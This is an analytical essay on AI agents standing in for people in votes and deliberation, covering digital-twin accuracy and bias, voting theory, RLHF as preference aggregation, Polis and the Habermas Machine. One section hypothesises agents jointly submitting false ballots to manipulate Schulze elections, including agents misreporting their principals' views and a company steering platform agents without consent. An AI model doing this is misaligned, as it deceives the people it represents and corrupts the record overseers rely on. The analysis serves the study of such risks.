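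Peng and colleagues provide the most informative comparison with baselines. They ran 19 preregistered studies on members of an American panel and on their digital twins, agents that the researchers built from the 500 survey answers. Many of the 164 outcomes were new, so the model could not have memorised those results. Accuracy here means one minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the scale.

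The twins scored 0.748. The same panel's consistency on retest, which an earlier study had measured on different tasks, was 0.817, so the twins reached 92% of that level. But random answers scored 0.629, so the twins covered only about 63% of the distance between random answers and a person's own consistency. Twins given just 14 demographic facts did about as well as twins given all the data, so by this measure, more than two hours of questions added almost nothing.

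The extra questions did help tell people apart. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged only about 0.2 across outcomes, but it was higher with the full record than with demographics alone. A conventional machine-learning model needed about 180 people's answers to the actual question to match the twins, which needed none. A twin might therefore correctly predict that Ruth wants a longer wait than her neighbour and still be wrong about which of them would vote for 60 days. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5 did not.

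Correlations are also easy to misread. Peng and colleagues note that the interview study's higher figure is a different kind of correlation, calculated across all the questions that one person answered. An agent can do well on that measure just by knowing which statements almost everyone agrees with. The correlation across people on a single question is a better guide to whether an agent represents Ruth or the average voter. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calculates both, using people who repeated the same 17 tasks in a later wave.

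Another option is to ask the principals. CIP proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if people can't distinguish its decisions from those they would have made themselves. Anthis and colleagues found that participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. Their agreement probably rules out gross errors, but people may accept a reasonable statement made in their name even if they would have said something else. A stricter test would have Ruth write down her answer before she sees her agent's.

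### Producing the outcome that taking part would have produced

Jarrett and colleagues argue for judging an agent by the outcome of the process it takes part in, rather than by how closely it copies a person's statements. Exact copying is stricter than necessary, because Ruth's agent needn't reproduce her spelling or her jokes. Close copying can also be insufficient, because a small difference in what the agent says early in a discussion may change what everyone says later.

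Let $\pi^*$ stand for how all the participants would really behave, and $\tilde\pi$ for their behaviour when agents replace one or more of them. A decision mechanism $\tau$ turns behaviour into an outcome $\omega$. It might be a vote or a mediated discussion. Because people and mechanisms can be unpredictable, $f(\pi,\tau)$ gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each participant values an outcome. The measure is then

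$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T,\;Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathcal L\Big(\mathbb E_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\mathbb E_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the size of the gap between the two lists of expected values. The maximum picks the worst case among the mechanisms $\mathcal T$ and the valuations $\mathcal Q$ under consideration. Despite the name, a lower number is better, and zero means that the agents were perfect stand-ins. A perfect copy always scores zero, but so does an agent that differs from its principal only in ways that don't affect anyone's expected payoff.

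How strict this test is depends on the mechanisms in $\mathcal T$. In the earlier example, five agents settled on 0, 14, 60, 90 and 365 days. If Ruth's agent reported 60 days and she would have held out for 90, her own participation would have moved the median from 60 to 90. If the person whose agent reported 365 really wanted 100, the median would stay at 60, so an agent off by 265 days would count as a perfect representative. Under the mean, the same error would shift the result by 53 days. In a vote among millions, one person's agent almost never changes the outcome, so replacing one person at a time would pass nearly any agent. The test therefore needs to replace many people at once.

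Jarrett and colleagues used 1,662 sessions from a British study with 2,290 participants. Groups of three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The agents replaced people only in the criticism step. Each agent received the draft, the opinion of the person it represented on that question, and that person's opinions and criticisms from other questions. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to maximise the probability of the real criticisms, then tested them on 462 people who were not in the training data.

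Models that had not been fine-tuned made the final statement noticeably worse for the people they replaced, according to a model that estimates how much each participant would agree with it. Fine-tuned models caused little or no loss, even when agents replaced the whole group. The larger model did better. For example, when one participant worried that a wealth tax would drive rich people away, the larger model's critique made the same point, while the smaller model just praised the draft.

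These results are good, but the task was fairly easy because each agent already had its principal's written opinion on the question. The mediator also tends to disregard unusual criticisms, which makes it hard for a single bad agent to do damage. A model estimated how much people would agree with the new statements, and no human judged them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest basis for any claim of fidelity, and they intend their agents for simulation, not as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions.

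### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose 100,000 agents vote on a 90-day wait that 55,000 of their principals support and 45,000 oppose. Each agent has an 85% chance of voting as its principal would, whichever side the principal is on, and the errors are independent. About 8,250 supporters' agents vote no by mistake, and about 6,750 opponents' agents vote yes. That leaves roughly 53,500 votes in favour, and chance will rarely change the count by more than a couple of hundred. The side that most principals support still wins, but by a slightly smaller margin.

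Now suppose there are still 15,000 errors, but the underlying model is biased against long waits, so every error counts a supporter as an opponent. The proposal gets 40,000 votes and loses badly. The agents are still right 85% of the time, and a test that reported only accuracy would give both systems the same score. Adding more agents doesn't help, because it reduces the effect of chance but not the bias. If all the errors go against the proposal, even agents that are right 95% of the time would produce a tie.

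Independent errors don't cancel completely either. If true support is $p$ and accuracy is $a$ on both sides, expected support in the count is

$$\tfrac12+(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

which is always closer to half than the truth is, as long as the agents are better than chance but imperfect. With 85% accuracy, 70% support becomes 64%. This makes no difference under majority rule, but it would sink a constitutional amendment that needs two-thirds.

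Real agents have shown systematic biases. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so a whole panel of twins estimates the average about as well as ten randomly chosen people would. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 94% of outcomes. Low and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents' written opinions, which were more alike when the agents wrote from memory than when they wrote after an interview on the topic. Peng and colleagues suspect that the shared model is responsible. If so, agents voting on rules for AI might well favour a shorter wait than their principals want.

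The errors also fall unevenly across groups. The American twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views far from the centre, and for people whose religious attendance was low or high. They correlated especially poorly with their humans on political questions, although only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political. In Brazil, Gudiño and colleagues found that every model predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than everyone else. They had retrained the models on balanced samples to check that this wasn't just because more liberals and graduates had volunteered. The two studies differ on centrists, but both found lower accuracy for less educated people. This is a problem because less educated people already tend to vote less, and personal agents are supposed to help those who lack the time to take part.

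### Shareholder votes as a trial

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying agents in company votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing what these investors want. Some large managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. An agent could learn an investor's views once and apply them to hundreds of proposals a year. A mistake would usually cost the investor little, and investors could check the agents by voting on some proposals themselves.

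Each agent would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person has invested. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or no first. If a thousand people have invested equal amounts and each has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, adding the probabilities gives 60% support, while rounding first gives 100%.

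They also hope that agents will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. This would help busy people, but an investor's actual vote could no longer show that the agent was wrong, because the agent's defenders could always reply that the investor hadn't studied the question. A fairer check would be to give a random sample of investors the time and information, then see whether they vote as their agents predicted. An investor assembly, a group of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders who deliberate and draft voting guidelines, could provide that sample.

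Fulay and colleagues overlook who runs such representatives when they call them "incorruptible". An agent that a fund manager controls is a platform agent, and the manager may have business with the companies whose proposals it votes on. Success with shareholders also might not carry over to citizens. Votes in a fund are weighted by the money invested, and twins seem to be more accurate for richer people, so the system would look more accurate in a fund than in an election where everyone's vote counts equally.

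### Conditions for using simulations in policy

A government could skip the personal agents and simulate the whole population to infer what people want. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, have two main worries about this. The first is that an accurate simulation can be used to harm people. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help improve the services they get, but it could also help a hostile government find the most effective way to deport them. The second is that inaccuracy is hard to detect, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

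Luo and colleagues set three preconditions for using simulations of marginalised groups in policymaking. First, policymakers should not treat the simulations as neutral technical results. Historical data about such groups often comes from discriminatory policies, so more of it won't necessarily correct the model. Second, developers should check the results against what communities themselves report. Third, developers should disclose which differences within a group the model can't capture. If developers can't do this, the policy record should state prominently that the simulation doesn't apply to that group.

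No one should simulate a population without its participation, either. That participation has to begin before the model exists, with people helping to decide which scenarios it covers and what it measures. Finally, somebody must be accountable for the simulation. The official record should name who commissioned it and who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioner should validate it, and the people it affects need a formal way to contest it.

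A simulated public differs from the traffic and economic models that governments already use without asking residents to help design them. A traffic model predicts where people will drive, whereas a simulated public can take the place of asking them what they want. Luo and colleagues fear that this turns a dispute about values into a technical finding that most legislators can't challenge. Personal agents meet part of the condition on participation if their principals agree to the interview and can correct the record. A twin that a company assembles from Ruth's purchase history without telling her doesn't meet that condition, even if it predicts her vote accurately.

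## Voting rules that combine many preferences

Even if every agent reported its principal's views perfectly, a legislature would still have to turn millions of reports into one decision. It does this with an aggregation rule, which turns a profile (a list of everyone's preferences) into a collective result, such as a ranking of the options, a single winner or a set of probabilities. The legislature has to choose the rule before it knows the preferences, so it needs to know how the rule behaves on any profile that might come up.

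Suppose the legislature asks nine agents to rank three ways of overseeing AI developers: mandatory audits (A), licences (B) and voluntary standards (C). Four agents rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B 6 to 3, B beats C 7 to 2, and C beats A 5 to 4. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the legislature picks, a majority of the agents would have preferred the same alternative.

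### Two impossibility theorems

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the rule can't remove the difficulty without creating another one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his five conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
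- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

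By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the example of the nine agents shows. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, never produces a cycle but fails independence. It gives A and B 10 points each and C 7. If the three agents who rank the options B, C, A swapped their last two, A would rise to 13 points and beat B, although no agent had changed its ranking of A relative to B.

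The political scientist William Riker went too far in concluding from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an illusion. One reason is that some questions never produce the full range of rankings. For example, if each voter has a favourite length for a waiting period and likes other lengths less the further they are from it in either direction, no other length can beat the median favourite in a majority vote.

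In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about voting rules that use no chance, accept every combination of rankings, pick one winner and have at least three possible winners. Any such rule either makes one voter a dictator or is manipulable, meaning that for some combination of rankings, a voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not show that such combinations are common or that a voter would recognise one.

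The waiting period is also an exception to this theorem, provided the legislature uses the median. In the earlier example, the five reports were 0, 14, 60, 90 and 365 days. The agent that wants 90 can't move the median of 60 closer to 90 by lying. But if the legislature used the mean, about 106, the same agent could report 11 days and get exactly 90.

### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed a way to resolve majority cycles in 1997. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) calls it arguably the most widely used method based on head-to-head contests and lists Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation among its users. Low and colleagues use Schulze's method on their platform to choose among statements that agents have written and ranked.

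The method compares indirect victories as well as direct ones. A path is a chain of head-to-head contests leading from one option to another, and it is only as strong as its weakest link. For the nine agents, the strongest paths are:

| From | To | Strongest path | Votes on each link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A → B | 6 | 6 |
| B | A | B → C → A | 7, 5 | 5 |
| A | C | A → B → C | 6, 7 | 6 |
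| C | A | C → A | 5 | 5 |
| B | C | B → C | 7 | 7 |
| C | B | C → A → B | 5, 6 | 5 |

A's paths to B and C each have strength 6, and the paths back each have strength 5, so A wins. In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 5 to 4 for C over A. Gaspers and colleagues measure each link by its margin of victory instead, and A still wins, with path strengths of 3 against 1.

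If one option beats every other head to head, the Schulze method elects it, a property listed in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that the method is also monotonic, so a winner can't lose because some voters moved it up their ballots.

### Agents that misreport together

The three agents who rank the options B, C, A get their last choice. If they jointly report C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so the Schulze method elects C, which all three prefer to A. This group manipulation works because the Schulze method fails Arrow's independence condition. The collective order of A and C flips even though every agent orders those two as before.

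All three agents must misreport for C to win outright. If only one does, A still wins, and if two do, A and C tie. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result concerns a voter acting alone, and a small change to the example produces such a case. Suppose two of the three agents sincerely preferred C, then B, then A, and the rules broke ties alphabetically. If the third agent reported sincerely, A and C would tie and A would win, but the third agent could make C win by misreporting on its own.

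Human voters find it hard to coordinate false ballots. They have to learn how others will vote, work out which false ballots would help, and agree to submit them. For several rules, including the Borda count, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and some researchers hoped that this difficulty would itself be a barrier. But Gaspers and colleagues proved that the Schulze method lacks this protection, however many manipulators there are. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) extended the result to voters with unequal weights and any number of options. NP-hardness would be weak protection anyway, since it only concerns the worst case, and with three options an agent has only six ballots to try.

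Gaspers and colleagues also proved that if any set of false ballots can make an option win or tie for first, the manipulators can get that result by all submitting the same ballot. This makes coordination much easier, because an organiser can send one ranking to every agent in the group. A company that controls a million platform agents doesn't need their consent. Keeping ballots secret until voting closes would make the others' preferences harder to learn, but agents could poll one another or estimate those preferences from past votes.

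C's victory would not be secure either, because seven of the nine agents prefer B to C and could elect B by all ranking it first. Six prefer A to B and could then elect A, which would start the cycle again. People rarely have time to complete this cycle, but agents could do it many times before the deadline, and the result might depend mostly on which coalition formed last.

Misreporting also makes the vote a less accurate record of what people want. Five of the nine ballots now rank voluntary standards first, although only two principals wanted them most. If Ruth is one of the three whose agents misreported, her agent got her a better outcome by recording a view she doesn't hold, and a legislator might later cite her ballot as support for voluntary standards. An agent advocate might do this out of loyalty, so the rules would have to specify whether it is allowed.

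Gaspers and colleagues point out that an official can also use the same mathematics to work out when the missing ballots can no longer change the winner, and then stop collecting them.

### Near-identical options

Agents can also influence a vote by proposing options. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, though not necessarily in the same order. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

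Some familiar rules fail badly when an option has a near-copy. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. But if someone adds a near-copy of A and its four supporters split evenly between the two versions, B wins with three. Under the Borda count, a copy can instead help the original. A and B are tied at first, but if someone proposes a copy of B that every agent ranks just below the original, B wins with 19 points to 16 for A, 10 for the copy and 9 for C. A's supporters could then add a copy of A and win by 25 to 22. Agents can write another version of a policy with almost no effort, so both sides could keep adding copies for a long time.

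The Schulze method elects A throughout because it is independent of clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) examines whether people can easily see this protection by following how a rule works. They can with the single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular option in each round, and with ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first. The Schulze method fails this test because it has no natural sequence of rounds to follow. A citizen who suspects a trick might want a rule she can follow by hand, even though an agent that can calculate would soon learn that copies are useless.

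Exact clones are also rarer than near-copies. Two proposals may differ only in whether audits happen every 12 or 18 months, but if even one agent ranks licences between them, they are not clones and the guarantee does not apply.

### Rules that weigh intensity

Ranked ballots count a mild preference as much as a strong one. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so a voting rule could not usefully take account of how strongly people felt.

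Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget, say 100 credits, to spend across many issues. Casting $n$ votes on an issue costs $n^2$ credits, so ten votes cost 100 credits, and the tenth alone costs 19. Because each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, a voter should stop buying when the next one isn't worth it to her, so the number she casts roughly reflects how much she cares about the issue.

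Suppose licences drop out and only A and C remain. Under majority rule, C wins 5 to 4. Under quadratic voting, the four supporters of A might care enough to spend 64 credits each and cast 32 votes in total, while the five supporters of C spend 16 each and cast 20. Audits (A) then win because their supporters feel more strongly. This is a better outcome only if a credit means the same to different people, which is the concern Arrow raised. Giving everyone an equal budget assumes that they all have the same total amount of concern to divide among issues.

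Under quadratic voting, a personal agent also has to know what its principal prefers and how strongly, but the survey agents described earlier differed from people's own answers by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Quadratic voting doesn't eliminate strategic voting either. Gibbard proved a wider version of his theorem that covers ballots other than rankings, and under quadratic voting the best ballot depends on how others vote. For example, Ruth would waste any credits she spent on an issue that her side was certain to win.

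Identity fraud can do more damage under quadratic voting than under majority voting, where each false account counts as only one person. With one account, 100 credits buy ten votes on an issue. Someone who splits the same credits across 100 accounts can buy one vote with each and cast 100. In general, splitting a fixed sum across $k$ accounts multiplies the votes by $\sqrt{k}$. If every false account receives its own 100 credits, 100 accounts can cast 1,000 votes on one issue. An honest voter who spreads her 100 credits evenly over 25 issues gets two votes on each, so each false account counts as much as five such voters on the targeted issue. Quadratic voting therefore has a greater need than majority voting for proof that each agent belongs to one person.

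Despite that proof, real people could still pool their credits. If 100 people each care about a different issue and act alone, each can spend her 100 credits on ten votes for her own issue. If they all agree to put one credit into each of the 100 issues, every issue gets 100 votes. Arranging this would be tedious for 100 strangers but fairly easy for their agents.

### Training a model as a vote

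AI developers already aggregate preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

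$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

This treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale of quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people actually want different things. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores.

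Suppose A, B and C are three chatbot responses, the nine agents are annotators, and every pair is compared equally often. The reward model gives A and B the same score, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B. It also predicts that 61% prefer A to C, but only 44% do. More data would not correct this, because no single set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

A Borda winner tends to be widely acceptable. This may suit a general assistant, but the rule can favour a bland response over one that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins and would leave A, B and C in a three-way tie. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses (the error measures that training minimises)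 that correspond to other classical voting rules. An engineer who chooses a loss function therefore also chooses a voting rule, probably without telling the annotators.

The clone problem also arises in training, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same response, and near-copies in the training data can shift the scores of unrelated responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide how to measure similarity, and that decision affects who gains.

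A reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other, a mistake that no standard voting rule would make. Reward models have to generalise to responses that nobody has rated, so they score features that responses share instead of giving every response its own score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a theorem by Ge and colleagues that a broad class of these methods, including standard Bradley–Terry training, can produce this mistake. The proof uses two almost identical responses. The features that separate them hardly affect the overall fit, so the model gets their order wrong while fitting larger differences elsewhere. This constructed case assumes fixed features and doesn't show how often deployed models make the mistake.

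### How far the result can fall short of average welfare

A developer might accept all of this if users were still satisfied on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility that the learned policy achieves}}$$

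A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get half the benefit they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. At $\beta=5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

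$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. The construction behind the proof is easy to put into numbers. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At $\beta=5$, the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest. A method that sees only who won has no way to find it. A larger sample doesn't help, because the missing information is how much people care.

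The choice of method still matters. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. The gap can be much wider when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do, because RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. RLHF's scores are least accurate for pairs of responses that annotators rarely compare, and a model kept close to the original may have to choose between those responses. The proof of exponential growth relies on the annotators' comparisons covering a very different mix of responses from the original model's, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

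An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion with or without that limit. It looks for a mix of responses such that no other allowed mix would be preferred to it on average. For the nine agents, this means choosing A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. A chatbot can easily vary its responses this way, but a legislature would struggle to defend drawing lots between audits and voluntary standards. Copeland's rule needs no lottery when there is a clear winner, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that its distortion is at most twice the minimum, however many options there are. Rules that rely mainly on people's top choices have distortion that grows with the number of options or exponentially with $\beta$, which is a reason not to ask agents only for their favourite when they can propose thousands of options.

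Asking each person for more information would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of voter types, but one is not. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. A personal agent that has interviewed its principal could supply both the extra comparisons and the strength of her feelings, although the latter would be the agent's own estimate.

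The outcome that is best on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model that can give different responses to different groups, including groups that overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which means that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best single choice instead of 78%. The method requires specifying the groups in advance and knowing who belongs to them. It also requires being able to give people different things, which is possible for coffee and chatbot responses but not for a law that has to apply to every developer.

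## Methods that combine opinions written in free text

All of these voting rules need a list of options before anyone votes. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could only choose between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. A compromise might have had more support than either, but nobody could vote for one. Similarly, Ruth wants a wait of 90 days, or fewer if independent testers have finished, but she can't vote for that if her ballot lists only waits of 14, 60 and 90 days.

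Three methods start from people's own words. Polis has people vote on one another's short statements and maps where they agree. The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group to endorse, and generative social choice produces several, so that each large enough subgroup gets one that fits its views.

### Polis

Polis is open-source software that became well known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. The convener, who runs the conversation, supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply, but they can add statements of up to 140 characters, which is enough for Ruth's condition about testers. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements.

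The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It finds the two directions along which the votes vary most and uses them as the axes of a map, where people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the people into two to five groups. The convener learns which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

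In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available, so it matters which ones come up. Polis draws the next statement at random, with weight

$$\Big[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\,\big(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\big)\Big]^2,\qquad a=\frac{A+1}{S+2},\quad p=\frac{P+1}{S+2}$$

where $S$ is the number of responses so far, $A$ counts agreements, $P$ counts passes, and $E$ is larger for statements that separate the groups more. The factor containing $2^{-S/5}$ favours new statements. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and the same $E$, but everyone agreed with one and disagreed with the other. Then $a$ is 11/12 for one and 1/12 for the other, and the popular statement is 121 times as likely to come up next. An unpopular statement can therefore drop out of sight before its supporters arrive. This may partly explain why 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement,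 although people may also just write agreeable statements. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave all statements equal weight, and Gelauff suggests using that period as a natural experiment.

The groups are less reliable than they look in a report. Each update starts from the previous map, so the result depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the exported data, which omit the earlier maps. Recalculating from the final votes gave the published number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, but when a convener announces that the public has two camps on an issue, that number may result from a setting in the software.

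Conveners can also use their power more directly, by rejecting statements that participants submit. They rejected 45% of submitted statements in the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type. Many of these may have been duplicates or off topic, but Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements, so Ruth wouldn't find out if hers was rejected.

### The Habermas Machine

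Polis can show that two groups both accept a statement, but it can't write a better one. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, tries to write one. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

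The sessions followed the same cycle of opinions, draft, critiques and revision that Jarrett and colleagues used to test their agents. Here people, usually in groups of five, privately wrote every opinion and critique themselves, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions. Another, the personalised reward model, predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combined the predictions. The participants then ranked a set of statements themselves, criticised the winner and ranked the revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the participants never spoke to one another.

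The process therefore includes a simulated election as well as a real one, and the simulated one influences which statements people see. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the final statements.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Another 155 people from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators',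 but no better at including the minority's view.

This is a modest win over mediators who had some training and could earn a generous bonus but weren't professionals, and the comparison had no critique stage. The evidence that critiques help is stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a statement more just because they worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. Participants ranked the revisions higher when the machine had received their critiques.

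Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. Support for the majority position rose, but the statements don't suggest that the minority simply gave in. The initial statements weighted the two sides in proportion to their numbers, and those written after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. The team got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, but it was repeating its own work with its own system.

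Most critics accept these numbers and object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be structured around reaching consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that values conflict and that democracy is valuable because it lets the losers keep disagreeing, whereas an AI system has to optimise for something. A group could write a shared statement and then vote on it, leaving the losers free to try again, but a legislator who reads only the statement won't know how many people accepted it reluctantly.

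AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The study didn't show them any AI output, so they might feel differently after trying it. Still, if sceptics don't take part, the process will underrepresent them on questions about AI in particular.

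### Generative social choice

On some issues, such as abortion, a statement that everyone accepts may have almost no content. Fish and colleagues therefore generate a slate of statements, each expressing a complete position, and ask for proof that the slate is proportional.

Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements on the slate $W$, and $u_i(\alpha)$ how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if some matching $\omega$ gives each person one statement from $W$, with $n/k$ people per statement (rounded up or down), and no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\vartheta$ meet all three of these conditions:

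$$|S|\ge \frac nk,\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\vartheta\ \text{ for all } i\in S,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\vartheta\ \text{ for all } i\in S$$

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one, the slate must serve at least one of its members to the same standard. Because the statement $\alpha$ can be anything, including a sentence nobody has written yet, this guarantee is much stronger than one about a fixed list.

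Suppose ten people need a slate of two statements, so five people can claim one statement. To keep the example small, only three statements are possible, and people rate each from 0 to 6 for how well it captures their view.

| Statement | Ruth and five others | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 90 days, or less if independent testers finish | 6 | 0 |
| No compulsory wait | 1 | 6 |
| Developers should act responsibly | 3 | 3 |

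A slate that contained only the vague third statement, twice, would fail because Ruth's group has six people, which is more than five, and all of them rate the first statement 6 and the third statement 3.

The procedure that Fish and colleagues propose picks the statement whose fifth-highest rating is highest, matches it to the five people who like it most, removes those people and repeats. Here it picks the 90-day statement first and removes five of the six people on Ruth's side. The sixth remains with the four opponents, and the procedure now picks the statement whose lowest rating among these five is highest. "No compulsory wait" would get a 1 from the person on Ruth's side, so the vague statement wins with a 3. The slate meets the guarantee because four people are too few to claim a statement, but 40% of the group gets only the vague statement. A slate with "No compulsory wait" in second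 place would also have met the guarantee. With five statements instead of two, any two people could claim one, and everyone would get a statement they rate 6. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore decides how large a minority must be to claim a statement.

The proof assumes that a language model can report exactly how any person would rate any statement, and can find the best statement for a group among all possible statements. Finding that statement may require the model to read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee proportionality if the model can read only somewhat fewer than $n/k$ people's opinions at a time. Even if it can read an eighth of them, the number of calls to the model may grow exponentially.

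These proofs rely on contrived populations, in which almost any small group has a statement that only its members like. If opinions have more structure, the model can read a random sample whose size doesn't depend on the population. The required size is proportional to

$$k^4\left(d+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

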